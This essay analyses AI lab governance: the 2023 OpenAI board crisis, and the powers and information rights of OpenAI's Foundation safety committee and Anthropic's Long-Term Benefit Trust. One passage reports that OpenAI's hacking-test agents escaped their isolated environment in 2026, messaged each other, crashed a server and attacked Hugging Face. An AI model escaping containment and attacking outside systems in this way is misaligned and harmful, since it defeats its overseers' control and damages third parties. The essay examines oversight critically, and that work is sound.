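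The complaint about safety approvals matters most for oversight, and it comes from a press report. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, which draws on insiders' accounts. According to this summary, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that OpenAI's joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. If the report is right, directors had false information about a safety check, which they could have corrected by reading the committee's records.

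Toner has also said publicly that Altman lied to other directors when he was trying to push her off the board. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* notes that this matches earlier reports in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Sutskever testified that Toner published an article in October 2023 praising Anthropic, a competitor, and that he thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to do so. He discussed her possible departure with Altman and, at least at one point, supported it. Altman therefore had an arguable reason for wanting her to go, but he is accused of misleading other directors while trying to remove her, which would be easiest if they seldom told each other what he had said.

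Toner testified by video that no single incident caused Altman's dismissal, and described a pattern of behaviour that concerned "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Murati testified that she had worried about Altman's leadership, but that his removal had put the company at risk of falling apart (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*, 2026).

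The sworn testimony is therefore good evidence that people close to Altman had stopped trusting him, but weaker evidence for the specific incidents, most of which became known through interviews and the press.

### How the memo reached the board

Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. They had not been in frequent contact before. After several conversations, one or more of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever testified that he thought dismissal was appropriate.

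He sent the memo only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, in a form that would disappear after they read it. When a lawyer asked why he had not sent it to Altman, he said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, puts the material at about seventy pages, which may include both memos. It adds that Toner and McCauley took them as confirming concerns they already had.

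Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. They included messages between Altman and Brockman, so the directors had some original documents as well as hearsay. But Sutskever checked very little of what Murati told him. He repeated her account of why Altman had left an earlier job at the start-up investor Y Combinator without asking Brad Lightcap, the other executive she had heard it from. He also repeated her claim that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman, without asking Brockman.

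OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about the memo's passage on GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. The passage accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about the safety committee's role. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through the committee, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. The memo named several people the directors might want to talk to, but he did not recall discussing this with the directors. He now thinks second-hand knowledge should prompt further investigation.

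The memo could still be true, and Sutskever didn't say it was false. A worried colleague's memo is a good reason to open an inquiry, but it was weak grounds for dismissing a chief executive without one, especially when the main informant was also the person the board had chosen to take over. Sutskever himself called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

The four directors had reason to hurry, because interviewing five or six executives would probably have alerted Altman within a day. Appointing a special committee would also have alerted him, since the board would have had to do it openly. So they settled the matter before Altman and Brockman knew about it, much as the board majority at Morgans Hotel Group had done to Jason Kalisman.

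Sutskever said in his deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had not proposed it earlier because it didn't seem feasible until a series of departures left a majority of directors who were "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The board therefore lacked information partly because it lacked power, since a director who worked inside the company kept his doubts from the outside directors when he thought they didn't have the votes to act on them. Staff who doubt that directors can protect them have even more reason to stay silent, because they don't have a seat on the board.

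### Altman's answers, the law firm's review and the trial

At the trial, Altman rejected testimony that he had been dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Musk's lawyers also asked about OpenAI's dealings with Stripe, the chip company Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Altman has a financial stake in all three. Such stakes call for careful disclosure, but they don't prove that he hid anything from directors.

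OpenAI's main answer to its former directors has been a review by the law firm WilmerHale. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, oversaw it. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

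This conclusion only partly clears Altman, because a board can dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing he has done requires it. The finding about safety also fits what Toner said in a December 2023 interview, described in The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*, where she attributed the dismissal to a lack of trust. The summary did not address whether Altman had told directors about the fund, or how many enhancements the safety committee had approved.

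Outsiders cannot check the review either. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had not explained how the reviewers reached their conclusion or shared the report inside or outside the company. Taylor and Summers got their board seats through the settlement that restored Altman, so a finding against him would have been awkward for them. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence but was too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

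The trial did not decide whether Altman had been candid. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to find for OpenAI. The jurors did not rule on the merits because they found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for filing the suit (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Bloomberg Law described the case as heading to appeal with its core claims untested.

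Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled what Altman told directors about a safety committee. Altman's integrity took up hours of testimony, but Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* says the jury would have been deciding whether OpenAI's founders had misused Musk's donations and broken promises to him.

Each of the main witnesses had something at stake. Altman was defending his job, and Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI that had grown since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. His criticism of Altman is more credible because it could have cost him money. The directors probably did not know things that a board should know, but it is much harder to tell whether Altman meant to mislead them.

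### Power and dependence

The rival explanation starts with what each side needed from the other. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson argued that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, or P(AB) = D(BA). B's dependence increases the more B wants something A controls, and decreases the easier it is for B to get it elsewhere.

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed this idea into resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). In their account, an organisation depends on an outside party to the extent that it needs a resource to survive, the outside party can decide who gets the resource and how, and few other sources exist. Whoever controls such a resource can influence the organisation's decisions without any formal right to make them.

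The theory overlaps with Michels's point about leaders who are hard to replace, but it treats power as a relationship that can change over a weekend. If a rival offers to hire everyone at an organisation, the staff gain power over their employer that day, even though they have learned nothing new and their contracts have not changed.

Resource dependence also makes a different prediction from the economic models. Aghion and Tirole's model assumes that people will carry out the board's decision, so a board that knows enough can choose the project it prefers. Under resource dependence, a perfectly informed board still loses if the people it needs refuse to carry out its decision and it can't replace them.

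Above all, OpenAI's board needed skilled researchers and computing power, and Microsoft supplied the computing power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes Altman telling an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off OpenAI's access to its servers. Microsoft's contracts presumably limited how abruptly it could do that, but nothing stopped it from offering jobs to OpenAI's employees.

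The board had little that Altman needed. He could raise money for a new company or join an existing one, and he owned no OpenAI shares that the directors could threaten to take away. In Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026), he calls his lack of equity a mistake, though his reason is that it confused people.

### The five days

The board announced Altman's dismissal on the Friday in a short statement. It wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. A few days later, Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* described the reason as still confusing, even though the company had by then offered more official explanations. The directors may have feared a lawsuit or wanted to protect Murati, whose screenshots filled the memo. Either way, they asked employees to accept the loss of a popular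 leader on trust.

The directors had misjudged how employees would react. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Toner and McCauley were seldom in the office except for board meetings, and not always then, so they had little chance to correct him. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that the board may have misread the strength of both the company's daily work and its reliance on Microsoft because it was distant from them. The directors therefore lacked information about their own power as well as about Altman's conduct.

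The executives soon told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner later said she was responding to pressure from a company lawyer, which she called an intimidation tactic.

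In Emerson's terms, the remark was the strongest reply available, though it sounded reckless to many people. A party can reduce its dependence on another by caring less about what the other controls. Directors of a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity could, in principle, prefer no company to one they could not oversee, which would greatly weaken a threat to destroy it. This could work only if the directors were united and the executives believed them. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with Toner in extreme circumstances, but at that moment his answer was "definitely" no.

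The board also had to replace Altman. It first chose Murati, but she began trying to bring him back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch. Over the weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it, and remembered Toner as the most supportive of the other directors. The talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A merger would have given the board experienced executives, but it would not have obliged OpenAI's researchers to stay.

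Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman a new subsidiary to run and assured all OpenAI employees that it had jobs for them. Employees could now threaten to leave together and work under the same leaders, with Microsoft supplying the computing power. Researchers who resign one by one end up at different companies and lose their colleagues and projects.

Their letter to the board threatened exactly that. 凤凰网科技 reports more than 700 signatures out of about 770 employees, while AIChief reports more than 750. Even the lower count is about nine in ten employees. The signatories wrote that the way the board had removed Altman and Brockman "undermined our mission and company", and complained that the board had replaced Murati within two days. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever also signed.

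Employees risked little by signing the letter, because nobody had to resign unless the board refused to give in. The letter is therefore strong evidence that employees wanted Altman back, or at least wanted the crisis to end, but weaker evidence that 700 of them would have left. The directors could not test this threat without risking the company. Three of the four agreed to leave, and Altman returned under a new board that included D'Angelo, the fourth.

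### Shares, loyalty and "amoral drift"

Employees had money at stake too. OpenAI was arranging for outside investors to buy some of their shares, which they had had few earlier chances to sell. When the sale to the investment firm Thrive Capital closed in February 2024, it valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that after the dismissal, investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering revaluing the company's equity at zero.

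The chapter takes its title from a term the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined for the way listed companies gradually give up social commitments. In their account, this happens because directors fear a takeover by a bidder who promises higher profits and believe they have a duty to maximise value for shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit board had protected itself against ordinary shareholders. But the company had paid employees and Microsoft partly in rights to future profits, and they could take away the labour and computing power it ran on, which few shareholders can do. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders".

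This explains very well why the board's legal protections were of so little use. It is less certain as an account of people's motives, which the chapter describes as partly speculative. Altman attributes his support to having brought together people motivated by the same mission. Some employees may have signed the letter out of loyalty to him, or because the board had given them no good reason for firing him. An employee who believed in OpenAI's mission and owned shares in it had two reasons to sign, and we can't tell from the signature which mattered more. Comparing employees with large and small shareholdings might help, but about nine in ten employees signed, so there would be little difference to find.

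"Drift" is also a slightly odd word for the dispute. Toner said the board acted over trust, and nobody has shown that it was trying to stop a particular profitable product. Even if profit explains why the board could not remove Altman, it may not explain why the board wanted to.

Huet (2024), in *OpenAI Part 5*, stresses Altman's political skill as well as the employees' revolt. Altman probably handled the negotiations better than the directors did. But his skill would have mattered less if Microsoft had stayed neutral or most of the staff had been content to work for Murati.

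### Would earlier, verified information have changed the outcome?

The behaviour of Murati and Sutskever is the best evidence that information alone would not have been enough. They probably knew more about the accusations than anyone else on the board's side, because Murati had supplied most of the evidence and Sutskever had written the memo. Yet within days both were working for Altman's return. Neither explained this by saying the accusations had turned out to be false. Their reasons concerned OpenAI's dependence on Altman. Sutskever testified that he was trying to save the company from destruction, and Murati said in June 2026 that it would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted.

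Murati's choice also shows that dependence was not fixed. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and did not realise that she was the wind. If Murati, as interim chief executive, had defended the decision to staff and told them what she had seen, some of them might have hesitated, and Microsoft would have had less reason to prepare for a mass departure. The directors could have found out before the Friday whether she would do this. Choosing a successor without securing her public support was a serious mistake, and better information about Altman would not have prevented it.

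Verified evidence might have helped the board win such allies. An outside lawyer's report on five proven incidents would have been much harder to dismiss than one sentence about candour. An investigation might also have convinced the directors that some of the accusations were wrong. But it would have taken weeks, which Altman could have used to talk to employees, investors and directors, so the board could not easily have verified its evidence and still surprised him.

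Information would have made the most difference a year or more earlier. If directors had routinely received the safety committee's decisions directly from the committee, they would have seen at once whether it had approved one enhancement or three. They could then have asked Altman for an explanation and required notice of launches or a full list of his financial interests. These measures would have annoyed him, but 700 people probably would not have threatened to resign over a reporting rule. By November 2023, the directors trusted Altman so little that they dismissed him, the step for which they most needed the cooperation of staff and Microsoft.

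The board lacked both information and power, at different stages. On the directors' account, poor information kept them from correcting Altman when the corrections needed were still small. Dependence better explains their defeat once they had decided to remove him. Reforms that improve a board's access to information can therefore be worthwhile even if they would not have prevented Altman's return.

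Asked in November 2026 on The Verge's podcast *Decoder* whether she would vote the same way again, Toner answered "of course" and said the directors had known it would be painful. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that she thinks the world is in a bad position if its hopes depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures that involve more people with more points of view. More people would help a board notice problems and compare accounts, but would do less to reduce its dependence on the chief executive unless some of them could run the company, or persuade its staff to stay, after the chief executive left.

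Several documents could change this assessment. The full WilmerHale report might show which accusations the firm checked and what it found. Microsoft's internal messages might show whether it was ready to hire more than 700 people, and how soon it could have given them computers to work on. The safety committee's records from winter 2022 matter most for the question of candour. If they show one approval, Altman's reported statement to the board was wrong on a matter of safety, though they would not prove that he knew it. If they show three, the most serious complaint about what directors were told would have no basis.

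## What overseers of OpenAI and Anthropic can find out

The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 relied largely on a colleague's memo. OpenAI has since agreed to written rules about who oversees its safety decisions and what information they receive. Anthropic wrote its own rules into the share structure it went public with in November 2026. At both companies, the powers to appoint directors, stop a release and inspect records are separate, so an overseer may have one without the others.

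### Who appoints OpenAI's directors

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists them most fully. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives much the same list and adds that Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, "all of humanity".

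The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, received only about 26% of the company, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it holds them, its board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, to sell itself or, with a few exceptions, to create other shares with the right to vote for directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

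Few overseers have more formal control over appointments than the OpenAI Foundation. But nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Report Card, a critics' assessment of the agreement's first year. One of the nine is Altman, the chief executive, so he sits on the body that appoints the directors who can dismiss him.

The overlap does make the Foundation better informed. As company directors, the nine can inspect the company's records, so they don't have to wait for someone to brief the Foundation. But if executives leave something out of the company board's papers, nearly all the Foundation's directors will miss it too. A director who has backed a launch plan at the company will also find it hard to question that plan at the Foundation. The memorandum's remedy is annual training, given by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers,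 to remind these directors that their duty is to the mission.

Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. A customer relationship is a fairly weak reason to expect deference, but the company's board decides which of its own members count as independent, and it has not explained how it decides.

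### A committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can demand extra safeguards and can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also commits the company to a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This committee is separate from the joint safety committee with Microsoft described in accounts of 2022.

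The power to delay a model is in one respect more useful than the power to dismiss a chief executive. Dismissing Altman turned most of OpenAI's staff against the board. Delaying one model for a month leaves everyone in their jobs, so employees have much less reason to revolt and the committee can tolerate an occasional mistake.

The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. According to Not For Private Gain, he also testified that nobody had pushed back. This is sworn evidence, but Kolter was describing his own committee's work. Outsiders don't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that the delays mattered little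 to them.

His testimony also shows that overseers can use a right to approve to get information. Aghion and Tirole suggested that a principal could withhold approval until the agent produced evidence that a proposal was safe, and the committee seems to have done roughly that. It can wait until it understands the results, and the executives who want to launch have to supply what is missing, so the committee doesn't have to guess which document to ask for.

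This works only when somebody needs the committee's approval, such as for a release. Dangerous things can also happen during training or internal tests. The committee's authority over "model development and deployment" could cover both, but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a matter of safety and security. It is therefore unclear whether the committee could refuse to let a risky test begin.

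### What the committee may see

The memorandum requires the committee's chair to be a director of the Foundation but not of the company. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, and any further information they get about safety and security.

These rights cover only what the company's directors receive, so if executives keep a test result from them, this clause gives Kolter no claim to it. Staying off the company's board makes him more independent, but it also means he lacks a director's right to its records, which Jason Kalisman enforced as a director of Morgans Hotel Group. Kolter's access to the operating company depends mainly on agreements between it and the Foundation. If executives broke them, the Foundation would have to enforce them, and most of its directors also sit on the company's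 board.

The clause about attending meetings and receiving papers also names only the chair. Paul Christiano, the other director who sits only on the Foundation's board, is on the committee but gets no rights from the clause. Any other committee members are company directors, with a director's full right to the company's records. The most independent members therefore have the weakest legal claim to information. They can partly make up for this by asking a colleague who sits on both boards to request a document, if the colleague is willing and allowed to share it.

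Another commitment, a support and services agreement, could matter more. It requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the employees, models, advanced research and other resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company can't end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent.

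Such an agreement could give overseers access to more than the board papers. The committee could ask to speak to the people who tested a model, or borrow an engineer to check their results. But the memorandum does not give the committee itself this right. The full Foundation board makes the final decision on what it needs, and nine of its eleven members also direct the company they would be making demands of. The memorandum also doesn't promise that employees could speak to the committee without their managers present.

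It isn't clear that anyone has used the agreement for oversight. In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

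Weber would have expected executives to tolerate an overseer who reads their reports and to resist one with its own experts. An overseer without staff fits that prediction, but executives may never have had to resist. Taylor's answer suggests that the Foundation's leaders don't see a need for oversight staff. If so, the committee's part-time members are short of help because of an assumption that they themselves could change.

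### When did the committee learn about the 2026 incidents?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could hack into computers. The agents escaped from their isolated test environment and spent a weekend attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain pieced together what OpenAI's staff had seen beforehand. In May, a team noticed that agents that should have been isolated were exchanging messages, but didn't understand what it meant. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. After the attack, the company took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

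As of early September, no public information showed when the Safety and Security Committee had learned of these events. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether it had any part in the decision to resume testing. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation, so the members found out at some point. The memorandum sets no deadline for telling them about an incident, though the unpublished contract might.

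The known facts fit several explanations. Executives may have known about the escapes in June and kept them from the committee, which would be a clear case of executive dominance. Or the committee may have been told, misjudged the information, and agreed that testing could continue. The week's delay in July also makes it quite plausible that the warnings never got beyond the technical staff, and that senior executives knew almost as little as the directors. In that case, better access to executives' papers would not have helped. The committee would have needed to hear from the staff themselves, or to have a rule that any escape from a test environment is reported directly to its chair.

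To choose between these histories, an investigator would need to know when staff first reported the escapes, when an executive read the report, and when the committee heard of it. California may be able to find out. The OpenAI Report Card notes that the state attorney general's office has announced an investigation into the attack. Under the memorandum, his office also meets senior people from the company every quarter, but members of a Foundation committee only twice a year. In its routine meetings, the state therefore hears more often from the people running OpenAI than from the people overseeing it.

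### Paul Christiano's appointment

The memorandum required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least one director besides Kolter who did not sit on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, the Foundation appointed Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who also joined the Safety and Security Committee.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the danger of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and called these numbers subjective. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

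Christiano brings technical expertise, which is only half of what Weber thought an overseer needs. It makes any access he gets much more useful, because he knows which tests a careful developer would run and can notice when one is missing. A summary is more likely to satisfy directors without that background. His statement does not describe any terms he obtained for access to staff or documents.

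The OpenAI Report Card treats Christiano's appointment as the bare minimum, made at the last minute and possibly for publicity. It concludes that OpenAI met the requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Six weeks before a deadline isn't really the last minute, and Christiano could be an effective overseer even if OpenAI chose him partly for how it would look. The report's point about numbers is better, since two directors out of eleven cannot outvote the rest of the Foundation's board, for instance on what access the Foundation reasonably needs from the company.

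Two directors on the committee may not need to win a board vote to stop a release, since the committee holds that power. Their two votes count for much more on a committee of four or five than on a board of eleven. Whether they can stop a dangerous model therefore depends mostly on who else sits on the committee and whether a tie blocks approval.

The critics see some value in the agreement. When OpenAI completed the restructuring, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, though still contrary to its charitable mission. Ten months later, the campaign rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases and "potentially noncompliant" on resources for the Foundation. The favourable rating carries more weight because the campaign regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public.

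Much of the remaining doubt exists because three documents are unpublished: the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers, the contract containing its approval right, and the support and services agreement. California should already have the contract, because the memorandum obliges OpenAI to supply it promptly. Publishing all three would reveal few secrets about models. The committee's minutes are more sensitive, but even a list of when and why it asked for delays would let outsiders judge how much it knew. The documents will matter more if OpenAI sells shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

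### How Anthropic divides the votes

Anthropic is already listed. It dated its prospectus for investors, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), 26 October and amended it on 2 November. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

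The company has five classes of share, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets out. (Anthropic's Class N has nothing to do with OpenAI's and carries almost no votes.)

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General shareholder matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A limited list of matters | No |
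| F | Founder LLC, the seven co-founders' company | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board | No |

The trust's single Class T share elects four of the seven directors. The founders' Class F share doesn't count in those elections, but it decides the other three seats if the founders agree. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that when the company issues new shares, the weight of the Class F share rises to keep it at 50.1%. If the founders can't reach a majority, its votes generally follow those of the Class A holders, which would leave the decision to other investors.

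Class F will end eventually. Once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The trust would keep its seats, and Class A holders would elect the rest. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would make it slower to replace.

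### Who the trustees are and what they can decide

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has a background in global health. The trust did not start with a majority of the board, but the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says the number of directors it could elect would grow over time.

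Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic" and that each serves a one-year term. This gives executives some say in who will oversee them, though outsiders don't know how much. The consultation is harmless if trustees only ask for comments, but if they have learned not to propose anyone the company would dislike, executives influence the choice much as chief executives influenced who filled empty board seats when Lorsch and MacIver were writing.

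The trustees elect and remove directors and advise the company. They do not set strategy, and NDTV Profit found nothing in the prospectus that lets them dismiss the chief executive directly. To stop a release, they would have to persuade their four directors to vote against it, or replace them with people who would. Either would take time, and the trustees would first have to know of a reason to stop the release.

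The trust can also lose its board majority when one of its seats is empty. In early October 2026, the blogger loops counted three directors in the trust's four seats and three other directors on the board (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). Under the rules then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken a tie between the two groups. Even if the charter for the listing dropped that rule, the trust's three directors could not outvote the other three. The trust elects the director for the vacant seat, so trustees who want a majority need to keep it filled.

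### The board's committees and its chair

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both. As directors, they have a stronger legal right to information about Anthropic than Kolter has to information about OpenAI's operating company.

But Narasimhan runs a large company of his own, and neither man is known as an AI researcher. They would probably depend heavily on staff to explain a test result. The Standard doesn't mention any power for them to block a release. The board could give them that power, but without it they could only take their worries to the full board.

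Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs its board and sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a controlled company, in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. According to The Standard, Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The trust's share was meant to keep the board independent of commercial pressure, but it has also allowed the company to put an executive on its nominating committee.

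The committee can't stop the trust from electing whom it likes to the Class T seats. It can influence the rest of the board, and if the trustees ask it to suggest candidates, it may influence their choices too. As chair, Amodei has considerable control over what directors discuss and for how long. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix who holds one of the trust's seats, is the lead independent director and could offset this control by meeting the other outside directors without her. If the four Class T directors wanted an independent chair, they might be able to choose one, depending on what majority the bylaws require.

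None of this shows that she misuses these positions, and a chair who works at the company may spot problems that an outsider would miss. But she works closely with the chief executive, whose proposals the board must check, so the outside directors need a way to add agenda items without her agreement.

### What the trustees have a right to know

The trustees lack the legal right to information that the four directors they elect have, so what they can see depends mostly on the trust agreement and the company's promises. The agreement was still not public in early October 2026, according to loops. Accounts of the prospectus in NDTV Profit, The Standard and Libnanews describe the trust's votes in detail but mention no duty to send the trustees test results, incident reports or notice of a release.

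*The Filing*, on the anonymous blog thesythesis.ai, says the trust has a right to request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports. The blog is not a strong source, so this needs confirmation from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of its models. If the right exists, it would let trustees check a document that executives had written. It would still be weaker than a director's right, because a company can rewrite its own policy and a right to request a review may not guarantee one.

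Anthropic also describes the trust as advising the board and leadership on how to increase the benefits of AI and reduce its risks. Advisers need to know about the company, so trustees presumably hear a good deal when executives want their help. They can rely on this much less when executives don't want their opinion. Adams and Ferreira's model suggests that a chief executive is most open with advisers who can't overrule him. The trustees can replace a majority of the board, which gives Anthropic's chief executive a reason to be careful about what he tells them, even if he has nothing improper to hide.

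The best source for Anthropic's trustees may be the directors they elected, but it is uncertain whether those directors may talk freely to them. That depends on whether everyone understands the directors to be the trust's representatives. If the directors can brief the trustees, the trustees could know almost as much as the board does. Otherwise, they have to decide each year whether to keep directors without knowing how those directors voted on the hardest questions. OpenAI's Foundation largely avoids this problem because most of its directors also sit on the company's board, but that overlap makes the Foundation less independent.

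### Is the trust powerless, or does it control Anthropic?

The trust has power over the company because it appoints four of the seven directors, and a majority of a Delaware board can dismiss the chief executive. If the trustees became seriously worried, they could replace all four with people who shared the worry, and the founders' 50.1% would not count in that vote. The trust has this power even though it doesn't vote on most shareholder questions, can't dismiss the chief executive itself and, as far as anyone outside knows, can't demand a test result.

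Electing directors does not give the trust full control of the company. Nasdaq's definition of a controlled company depends only on votes for directors, but once elected, directors owe their duties to Anthropic and can disagree with the trustees. New directors would start out knowing less than the people they replaced, and they would get most of their information from the same executives. The trust is also untested in a crisis like the one at OpenAI in 2023.

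Other shareholders may also be able to override the trust. Before the listing, the company's charter allowed the Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock only if the trust and a supermajority of several classes agreed. loops inferred that any way to abolish the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement. thezvi thinks the founders and employees can now overrule the trust together. If they did, the employees would vote through their Class E shares, which they hold almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

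Employees who have pledged a lot of money to charity may care more than most about the mission, and they have less to gain personally from a higher share price. They could refuse to help the founders override the trust if the founders had plainly abandoned the mission. But they also work for the founders, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board. Requiring employees' votes for an override protects the trust if the founders have lost their staff's confidence. It would probably offer much less protection in a dispute over whether to delay a model that staff had spent a year building, especially if the trustees could not tell them what the tests had found.

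The employees' shares expire along with the founders'. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, but only well after the point when Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world. If so, the trust will be strongest only after many of the decisions it was meant to influence have been made.

Money also limits the overseers, though less than one might think from the largest figures. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments come to roughly $895.4 billion, and almost all of that will pay for computing and infrastructure. That would make it very hard for any board to stop the company's growth for years. But only $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, and Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale. If executives told directors that the company couldn't afford a six-week delay,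 the directors would have good reason to ask for the calculation.

For now, the trust has real power over who sits on the board, but nobody has shown that it has much influence over particular decisions. The trust agreement would reduce this uncertainty most, if it specifies what the company must tell trustees and whether Class T directors may brief them. The exact vote needed to override the trust matters nearly as much, because founders who need only a few employees to join them could override it far more easily than founders who need most of them.

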